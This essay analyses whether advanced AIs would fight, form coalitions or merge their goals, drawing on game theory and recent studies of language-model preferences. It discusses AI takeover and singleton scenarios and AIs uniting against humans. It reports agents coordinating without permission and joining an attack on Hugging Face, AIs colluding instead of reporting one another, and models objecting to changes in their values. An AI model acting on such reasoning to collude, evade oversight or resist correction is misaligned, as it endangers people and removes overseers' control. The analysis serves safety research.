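| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 4 |
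|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.19 to 1 | 52% | 54% | 67% |
| 1 month | 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 94% |
| 1 week | 16 to 1 | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Making force four times as decisive has the same effect as making the lead four times as long. So someone who expects slow progress could still expect one AI to dominate if they think small advantages decide fights between AIs.

When decisiveness is high, the weaker side would get little from a merger. If one AI has twice the other's force and a war would destroy a tenth of everything, then with *m* = 1 the weaker AI expects 30 per cent of the original total from fighting, and Nash's bargaining rule would give it 35 per cent. With *m* = 4, it expects about 5 per cent from fighting and would get about 10 per cent under Nash's rule. About half of that 10 per cent comes from its ability to make the war destructive. If the stronger AI could make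 one final demand, the weaker one would get only about 5 per cent, and the merger would look much like domination.

A decisive advantage can also grow, because the winner of one round has more resources for the next. Suppose two AIs spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting and, after each round, divide all resources in proportion to their chances of winning. With *m* = 0.5, a 4-to-1 advantage falls to 2 to 1 after one round and about 1.4 to 1 after two. With *m* = 2, an advantage of only 1.1 to 1 grows to about 21 to 1 after five rounds.

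Hirshleifer found that anarchy can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone has enough income to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy or break down into something less organised. The income condition could matter for AIs that multiply quickly, since each needs chips and power to keep running. Some might disappear because they could no longer get enough of these to compete, even if no rival defeated them.

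The formula depends only on the ratio of the two forces. In an earlier note, Hirshleifer distinguished this from a second basic kind of contest, in which the result depends on the difference between the forces. In one version of the second kind, a side with 2 units of force has a 73 per cent chance of beating a side with 1, but a side with 20 has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of beating a side with 10. If AIs competed this way, the stronger of two AIs growing at the same rate would move towards domination even though the ratio of their forces stayed the same.

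Nobody knows which formula, or what value of *m*, would describe a fight between AIs. Force would be very decisive if an attack could disable every copy of a rival at once, but less so if the rival had backups in many places, some of them offline. Kokotajlo has speculated that wars between AIs might consist mostly of manoeuvres and hacking, after which an AI that saw it was beaten would surrender and keep a little influence. But the winner would need some reason to let it keep that influence once it could no longer fight.

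### Stronger than any rival, or than all of them

Millidge distinguishes between being more powerful than any single rival and being more powerful than all rivals combined. A system that could beat each rival individually might still lose to several that joined forces.

In strategy games such as Civilization, a player who gets ahead can use captured land to raise larger armies and capture more land. Against the computer this often leads to an easy win, but human opponents can see it coming and unite against the leader. AIs might do the same without liking or trusting one another, if each feared the leader more than its allies.

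The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled which coalitions can last when members can't make binding promises. In their 2008 version, each member has a fixed amount of power. A group with more than half the total can eliminate everyone else and divide the prize among its members in proportion to their power. But the survivors face the same temptation, so before joining a group, each member must consider whether its allies will turn on it next.

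Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of those two would then eliminate the weaker. The AI with 4 won't join the AI with 5 against the weakest, because it would be eliminated next. The AI with 3 won't join either of the others for the same reason. Every possible pair therefore includes an AI that would refuse the alliance, so the three stay together even if they don't trust one another.

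If a fourth AI with a power of 10 joins, it is twice as strong as its nearest rival. But the other three have a combined power of 12 and their coalition is stable, so they eliminate the strongest AI and share the prize. It can't prevent this by offering one or two of them an alliance, because it is stronger than any two of them combined and could eliminate its allies afterwards.

The strongest AI would win if it had a power of 13, because the others together would have only 12. It would also win with a power of 10 if the weakest AI were absent, because the remaining two, with powers of 4 and 5, would have only 9 together. The presence of a very weak system can therefore determine whether the strongest one dominates.

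An AI that is strong, but not strong enough to win outright, is in danger. Acemoglu and colleagues found in later work that members of a ruling group may try to reduce their own power to stay in the group. In the example, the strongest AI could cut its power from 10 to 4.9 and form a stable coalition with the AIs that have 3 and 4, which would get slightly larger shares than in a coalition with the AI that has 5. The AI with 5 would then be left out, unless it cut its own power too. An AI might cut its power by destroying chips while the others watched, though they would have to be sure it had no more hidden.

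### What binding mergers would do to coalitions

Binding mergers would remove the fear that holds the three-way coalition together. The AIs with powers of 3 and 4 could merge into a single system with a power of 7 and defeat the AI with 5. If they divided the shares in proportion to power, the weaker one would get 43 per cent instead of 25, and the stronger one 57 per cent instead of 33.

The AI with 10 would also be much safer. It can win with any one partner, and the other three can win without it only if they all join together. The AIs with 3, 4 and 5 are equally useful as partners, because each has enough power to form a majority with the strongest AI. The Shapley value, a standard measure of bargaining power, is based on how often each party turns a losing group into a winning one when the parties join one at a time in random order. By this measure, the strongest AI gets half the prize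 and each of the others gets a sixth.

But they may not be able to settle on those shares, or on any others, because whatever they propose, some winning group can do better by changing who is left out. Suppose the strongest AI agrees to give the weakest 30 per cent and keep 70. The AI with 4, which would get nothing, can offer to take only 20 per cent, leaving the strongest with 80. Then the AI with 3 can propose that the three weaker ones merge and take a third each. The strongest can break up that merger by offering one of them 40 per cent.

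A merger of all four AIs would be stable if fighting to exclude any of them would destroy enough of what they have to share. Suppose they have 100 units, and any smaller group would destroy some of those units in defeating the rest. A division can satisfy every possible winning group only if the fighting would destroy at least 40 units. At exactly 40, the only stable division gives the strongest AI 40 units and each of the others 20. The strongest AI and any partner then have 60 units together, as do the three weaker AIs, which is the same amount either group could get by fighting.

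If defeating outsiders takes few resources, the bargaining may continue until some group completes a merger it can't undo. This would give an advantage to AIs that can check one another quickly, perhaps because they have similar designs. An AI offering good terms might be left out because inspecting its unfamiliar code would take too long.

### Could many systems last?

Several AIs might remain independent, neither conquering one another nor merging completely. Millidge thinks most returns in the real world diminish as effort increases. If that applies to intelligence, a small lead is less likely to turn into permanent control. He also points out that severe competition in nature hasn't produced a single organism that replaces all the others. There are many kinds of plankton, for example, even though the ocean is much the same in most places.

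He gives several reasons for this. An organism has limited energy, so becoming better at one thing usually means becoming worse at another. New species create opportunities for others. Competitors also have more to gain by specialising against a species when it becomes very common, which has a similar effect to a coalition forming against a leader.

The comparison has limits. Plankton can't recognise and destroy a future rival, and they can't agree to merge. An AI could also copy a competitor's useful abilities instead of evolving them. Millidge himself thinks AIs could escape one of the main limits on human empires, which is that a ruler who sends out a general has to worry that the general will seize power. An AI could send a copy of itself instead and stay in close contact with it.

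Distance would limit how much one system could control. Signals would take minutes to cross a mind spread around a star, and years to cross one spread over two star systems. An AI that wanted to settle distant galaxies would have to let its copies make most decisions alone, and their goals might change, so it might leave some regions to others. If defending a region is much easier than attacking it from another star, AIs that spread early could remain independent for a very long time. A leading AI that wanted to prevent this would have to stop its rivals from launching spacecraft while those rivals were still nearby.

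Millidge also suggests that minds might join only temporarily. Slime moulds live partly as separate cells, which come together to reproduce and then disperse. AIs could similarly combine for one project and separate afterwards. Such a union would avoid the risk of handing everything to a faulty successor. But each AI would have to keep a copy of its goals and a way to recover its resources, so its partners would again have to worry about betrayal.

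Millidge thinks everything may still end in a singleton, because a world with many powers can turn into a world with one, but a singleton is unlikely to let rivals form. Suppose the chance that a singleton emerges is 1 per cent per century. The total probability is then about 63 per cent after 100 centuries and over 99 per cent after 500. But if the chance halves each century as the systems spread further apart, the total stays below 2 per cent. The argument for an eventual singleton therefore works only if the risk persists, and Millidge doesn't show that it would.

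### Who would be left out?

An agreement among AIs might be good for every AI that signs it and terrible for everyone else, as in AI 2027. Kokotajlo compares humans facing coordinated AIs to people who faced better-organised outsiders, such as those whose lands the European powers divided among themselves. He imagines a Native American who makes the disastrous mistake of following Hanson's reasoning and expecting to benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among Europeans.

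The comparison supports the idea that AIs would cooperate against outsiders more than the idea that they would merge. The colonial powers never made a lasting peace among themselves, and more organised groups may also have harder coordination problems to solve, according to a reply to Kokotajlo. Rivalry sometimes protected weaker countries too. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France both found it useful to have a buffer between their colonies, which they would not have needed if they had been able to merge.

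Humans would also start in a different position from colonised peoples, because they build the AIs and own the chips and power supplies. As long as humans control these, AIs have to bargain with or deceive them. But colonial powers often wanted labour and trade from the people they ruled, while very advanced AIs might want neither from humans.

The coalition model shows how AIs' ability to merge could hurt humans even if it made no AI stronger. Suppose humans have a power of 3 and two AIs have powers of 4 and 5. If nobody can make binding promises, the AI with 4 protects humans, because it would be eliminated next if it helped the AI with 5 eliminate them. If the two AIs can merge, humans lose that protection. Humans can't join the merger on the same terms, since they can't rewrite their own goals or show anyone their source code. They could still ask for a share of what the joint successor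 produces, but they would have to make sure it kept its promise after it no longer needed them.

Humans would have a better chance if some of the AIs shared human goals. Millidge expects a large group of AIs with decent values to have strong reasons to unite against a paperclip maximiser. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI took over, humanity would have the same 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survived, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But a long war between AIs could kill people who weren't its targets.

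A merger could turn that 10 per cent chance into a small but certain share. Suppose ten equally strong AIs, one of them aligned, merge with equal weights. For people who mainly want to survive and live well, a tenth of the successor's resources would be far better than a one-in-ten chance of controlling everything. They would still have to make sure that the combined goal produced such a share, since a small weight can result in no resources.

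But six of the ten AIs would be enough for a majority. If a random six merged and excluded the others, the aligned AI would have a 60 per cent chance of being among them. Its real chance might be lower if it has to let humans shut it down or change it, which Dai thought would make it a difficult partner for AIs that allow neither.

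## Do present AI systems have goals that could be merged?

The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI have precise goals that they could write down as formulas. Most of today's leading AI systems are built on large language models, neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. Nobody writes a utility function into these models, and researchers disagree about whether training produces anything that works like one.

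### What if there is no function to combine?

When Dai returned to the idea of merging in 2019, a commenter objected that an AI might behave like a utility maximiser while its utility function was encoded somewhere in a neural network and very hard to write out. A related objection was that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, saying they could merge them is hardly better than saying humans could.

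Dai replied that the AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their utility functions, without writing the functions out, and then build a successor that optimises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He conceded that the AIs would probably still have to look inside the networks to decide the weights in that average.

If some AIs' goals were too entangled with everything else to isolate, Dai expected that other AIs would be nearly as intelligent but have cleanly separable goals, and that these would outcompete the rest because they could merge and so coordinate better. This argument works only if there are at least two AIs with separable goals.

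Dai also argued that AIs could merge without utility functions, by negotiating and jointly building a successor whose values are a compromise. He suggested the nearest human equivalent might be having and raising children together. He expected AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, to do this more easily than other AIs, which he thought was bad for humans.

This last reply avoids the need to extract a formula, but the AIs must still know how to give a new system the values they agreed on. Gatlen doubted that they could do so quickly. In AI 2027, the leading American AI designs its own replacement in about a month, and he put the chance that it could align the replacement well enough in that time at about 7 per cent. He also guessed a 90 per cent chance that the replacement would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99 per cent accuracy.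 These numbers are intuitions, but any AI that wants a successor with particular goals faces the same difficulty, even if it isn't merging with another AI.

The parties to a negotiation also have to compare possible successors. An AI without a formula for its utility function can do this if it can say which of two successors it prefers and its answers are consistent with one another. Researchers can test today's models for this consistency.

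### Choices between five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, swapping the order to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question, their method treats the utility of each outcome *x* as a random quantity with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

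P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The test is whether values fitted to some of the choices also predict the others.

The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models formed one in less than 1 per cent. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

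Mazeika and colleagues also found signs of these utilities inside the networks. They trained linear formulas, called probes, to estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it read a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. This gives some support to Dai's idea of isolating the relevant parts. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to make decisions. Nobody has yet shown that transferring the relevant part of a network to another system would also transfer its goals.

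The shape of the fitted utilities also matters for a merger. For different quantities of the same good, such as the number of lives saved, the formula U = *a* ln *N* + *b* often fitted the choices very well. This is a case of diminishing returns. Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI are dividing a single resource, and each values its share at the logarithm of that share. A successor with weight *w* on paperclips gives them the share *x* that maximises

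*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *x*)

The maximum is at *x* = *w*, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce the 60–40 mix that Alexander imagined, and even a small weight would secure some share. But the questions were about things like lives and animals, and an AI might value territory or computing power differently.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models objected more to the reversals that mattered most to them. This is compatible with mergers in which AIs rewrite their own goals, because an AI in a merger accepts the change in return for a successor that does more for its present goals. An AI that did not mind losing its goals would have no reason to bargain for them. The researchers say their result does not show that models actively resist changes to their values.

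### When a better version loses

A utility function that fits a fixed set of choices may fail on new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. A set about press freedom, for example, might range from heavy censorship to full legal protection. After checking these "ladders", they kept 100 and compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each.

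If a model's values are coherent, improving a statement should never make the model less likely to choose it over the same alternative. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences met this standard. The highest result was 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, and the lowest was 10.1 per cent, for a model that had not been trained to act as an assistant.

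When choosing directly between two versions of the same statement, the models picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. Problems arose when they compared those versions with something else.

Cyclic preferences can hurt an AI in a negotiation. Suppose an AI prefers draft A of a merger agreement to draft B, and prefers an improved draft, A+, to A. If it also prefers B to A+, its partner can propose replacing A+ with B and then B with A. The AI will accept both amendments and end up with A, which it likes less than the A+ it started with.

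The test is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. The models' choices still followed the general order of the ladders, and a version's position helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. So the study shows that the models' preferences are too rough for the fine trade-offs that make up most of a joint utility function, but not that the models have no preferences.

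Ajayi and colleagues also found that scores did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3 per cent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6. If more time to think makes models more coherent, AIs that deliberated at length before merging might do better still. But the gains were small on subjects where the models were least consistent, such as religion and personal freedom. The researchers suggest the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training data.

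AIs may also have to bargain for people or companies rather than themselves. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel, then asked for the person's preferences in dollars. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $350 for another. When asked directly how much more the second flight could cost before the person stopped preferring it, the model should answer $50. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements between answers to these two kinds of question, even after averaging over repeated answers.

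Their study measured the models' estimates of somebody else's preferences, so it is not evidence about the models' own goals. It is relevant to a merger between AIs that represent rival firms or governments, where the weights in the agreement could depend on how the negotiators phrased the questions.

### Do the preferences lead to action?

The theory of merging assumes that an AI's preferences drive its behaviour. The paperclip AI is a credible opponent because it would fight for paperclips. Mazeika and colleagues found that when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, though naming it did not require them to give anything up.

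Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first used the same kind of forced choices to rank outcomes for seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, so the models' preferences looked very coherent.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The instructions said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the instructions and low in the other. Other language models judged the two pieces of work without being told which version each came from.

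Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, since their work won 76.8 per cent of the time when the researchers simply urged them to make a strong effort.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor. They did take some account of the consequences, because their work got worse when the prize was something harmful, but that could be a trained reaction to harmful content rather than the pursuit of a goal. Either way, the experiment weakens the inference that an AI system with consistent rankings would fight, trade or merge to get what it ranks highest.

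Direct instructions influenced the models much more than their own rankings did. This suggests that, for today's systems, the goals most relevant to a merger may be the ones their users and developers give them. Someone could easily merge two agents' instructions by writing new ones that combined both. But whoever wrote them could change them again the next day. The agents would have given up nothing, and any binding agreement would have to be between their owners.

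### Consistent mistakes and random ones

An AI may also have a goal but pursue it too erratically for anyone to rely on. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary between attempts. Their measure divides the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model has high bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and high variance if it gives a different wrong answer each time. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A superintelligence steadily pursuing paperclips against its makers' wishes would have high bias and low variance.

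The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

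The researchers expect the failures of advanced AIs on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable but unwanted goal. If they are right, the AIs might have no stable goals to write into a joint successor. The successor would have the same problem, because it would have to act for a very long time and small random errors could build up.

But error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose one model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a better model has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance. The better model's error-incoherence is 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the first, although its variance is half as large. Hägele and colleagues also used mostly tasks with known right answers. They did not measure how consistently a model pursues an open-ended goal of its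 own, which a merger would depend on. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

Some of the randomness is also easy to remove. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. A joint successor could similarly have many copies of itself deliberate separately and then combine their conclusions. This would help with decisions it could consider in advance, but not with irreversible actions it had already taken.

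### Similar values without a bargain

AIs might come to share goals without ever negotiating. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. The models' preferences about American policies also clustered closely. The researchers suspect that this similarity arises because developers train their models on much of the same text.

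If two models learn similar values from the same books and websites, the process is very different from a merger. Neither model makes a concession, and neither one's power affects the result, whereas in a merger a stronger AI can demand a larger weight. The models also need no enforcement, because each is already acting on its own values.

Convergence would make war less likely only if the AIs preferred the same state of the world. Two models could answer every question identically and still be rivals. If both prefer "you receive more computing power" to "another AI receives more computing power", their fitted utilities match, but each prefers to have the computing power itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If another model had the same preference about *its* own wellbeing, a measure of similarity would count this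 as agreement.

Shared values could also be bad for humans. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although nobody meant to train it to do so. If a group of AIs all learned the same bias, none of them would bargain against it, whereas in a merger of AIs with different goals, at least one might have a reason to resist.

Later training could also make the models' goals diverge. Developers increasingly train AIs by rewarding them for completing particular tasks, and rival firms or armies may reward very different things. The evidence from early 2025 shows that models' answers to hypothetical questions converge, but AIs trained to compete with each other might not converge in the same way.

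### Averaging the weights

Engineers can already combine two neural networks by averaging their weights, a technique known as model merging. It often works well when both networks began as copies of the same model and then received different additional training. The merged network can have some of the skills of both, but averaging the weights doesn't generally average the networks' goals.

A very small network shows why. Suppose an AI's utility comes from three weights, *p*, *q* and *v*:

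U = *v* × (*p* × clips + *q* × tacks)

The paperclip AI has *p* = 1, *q* = 0 and *v* = 1, so its utility is the number of clips. The thumbtack AI could have any set of weights in the table. Its utility is the number of tacks with each set, so its behaviour is the same.

| Thumbtack AI's weights (*p*, *q*, *v*) | Utility after averaging with the paperclip AI |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 × clips + 1/2 × tacks |
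| 0, 3, 1/3 | 1/3 × clips + 1 × tacks |
| 0, −1, −1 | 0, whatever happens |

Averaging gives the intended compromise only in the top row. In the middle row, tacks count three times as much as clips, so the successor would make 300 tacks and no clips in the earlier example with two regions. In the bottom row, the negative signs cancel the paperclip AI's weights, so the averaged network has no preferences.

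An AI that expected its partner to average their weights could exploit this by rescaling its own network beforehand. The rescaling would not change its behaviour, so behavioural tests would not detect it.

Real networks have vastly more ways to encode the same behaviour. Two copies of one model usually keep a matching internal layout, which is why averaging their weights can work. AIs from rival developers may have different numbers of weights, with no natural way to pair them up. Dai's proposal avoids this problem because it would average the outputs of the two goal-encoding parts rather than their weights. The AIs would still have to find those parts and convert their outputs to comparable units.

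### Language models that read each other's programs

The theory of program equilibrium shows that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate where ordinary players would not. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could write and understand such programs.

The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing strategy names. Its accuracy was still 84.2 per cent when they scrambled nearly all the names in the code, so it was not just recognising familiar names.

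That is impressive for a language model, but the strategies came from a public library and were not written to fool a reader, whereas a rival hiding a flaw in a joint successor would be trying to do so.

In the next experiment, pairs of agents played each other. All used the same model, Kimi K2, but each had one of three sets of instructions: maximise its own score, do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or use deception where it helped. In each of ten stages, an agent saw the program its opponent had used in the previous stage, then wrote its own program to play ten rounds.

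The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coloured coins. A player gains a point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the opponent takes one of those coins. The instructions changed how the agents played. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the other side's tactics, while the deceptive agents tried to exploit the other side more often and were the only ones to use feints often. Yet the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost to them only moderately.

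The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first stage, then responded mainly to how the opponent had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that repaid cooperation with cooperation. That works because a cheated player can retaliate in a later round, but not after a completed merger.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that maximised their own score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. So even when agents could read all of each other's code, the outcome depended on the game and on which type was common at the start.

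These agents are closer to rivals than most in current experiments, because each gained points that the other might lose. But their goals came from a few lines of instructions, they shared the same underlying model, and they could lose only points in a game. No agent could give up its separate score for a joint one. The experiment therefore tests one skill that a merger would need, judging a partner from its code, but not whether agents would choose to merge.

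### Coordination among agents from one developer

A much larger case of coordination happened outside a planned experiment on cooperation. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on a July incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a test, although they should have been working separately. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

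Duclaux and colleagues cite the incident as a puzzle for game theory. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which seems irrational if each cared only about its own result. The researchers worry that AIs might cooperate in the same way when developers rely on them to check one another, for example when one AI is supposed to report another's misconduct.

The sacrifices would be less puzzling if the agents already had the same aim. An agent that wants the group to succeed, and doesn't mind which member does, loses nothing by ending its run when this helps the others. It behaves as if it had adopted a joint utility function, but it may never have had a different one to give up. The agents came from one developer and worked on the same kind of test, so similar training and instructions could explain much of their cooperation.

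The incident is therefore good evidence that large numbers of present AI agents can coordinate without their developer's permission. It is weak evidence that AIs with conflicting goals would merge, because the agents did not have to compromise between incompatible goals or trust a rival with control over the result. It bears more directly on the danger to outsiders, since hundreds of agents that already share a goal can act together against a third party without first solving the problems of bargaining.
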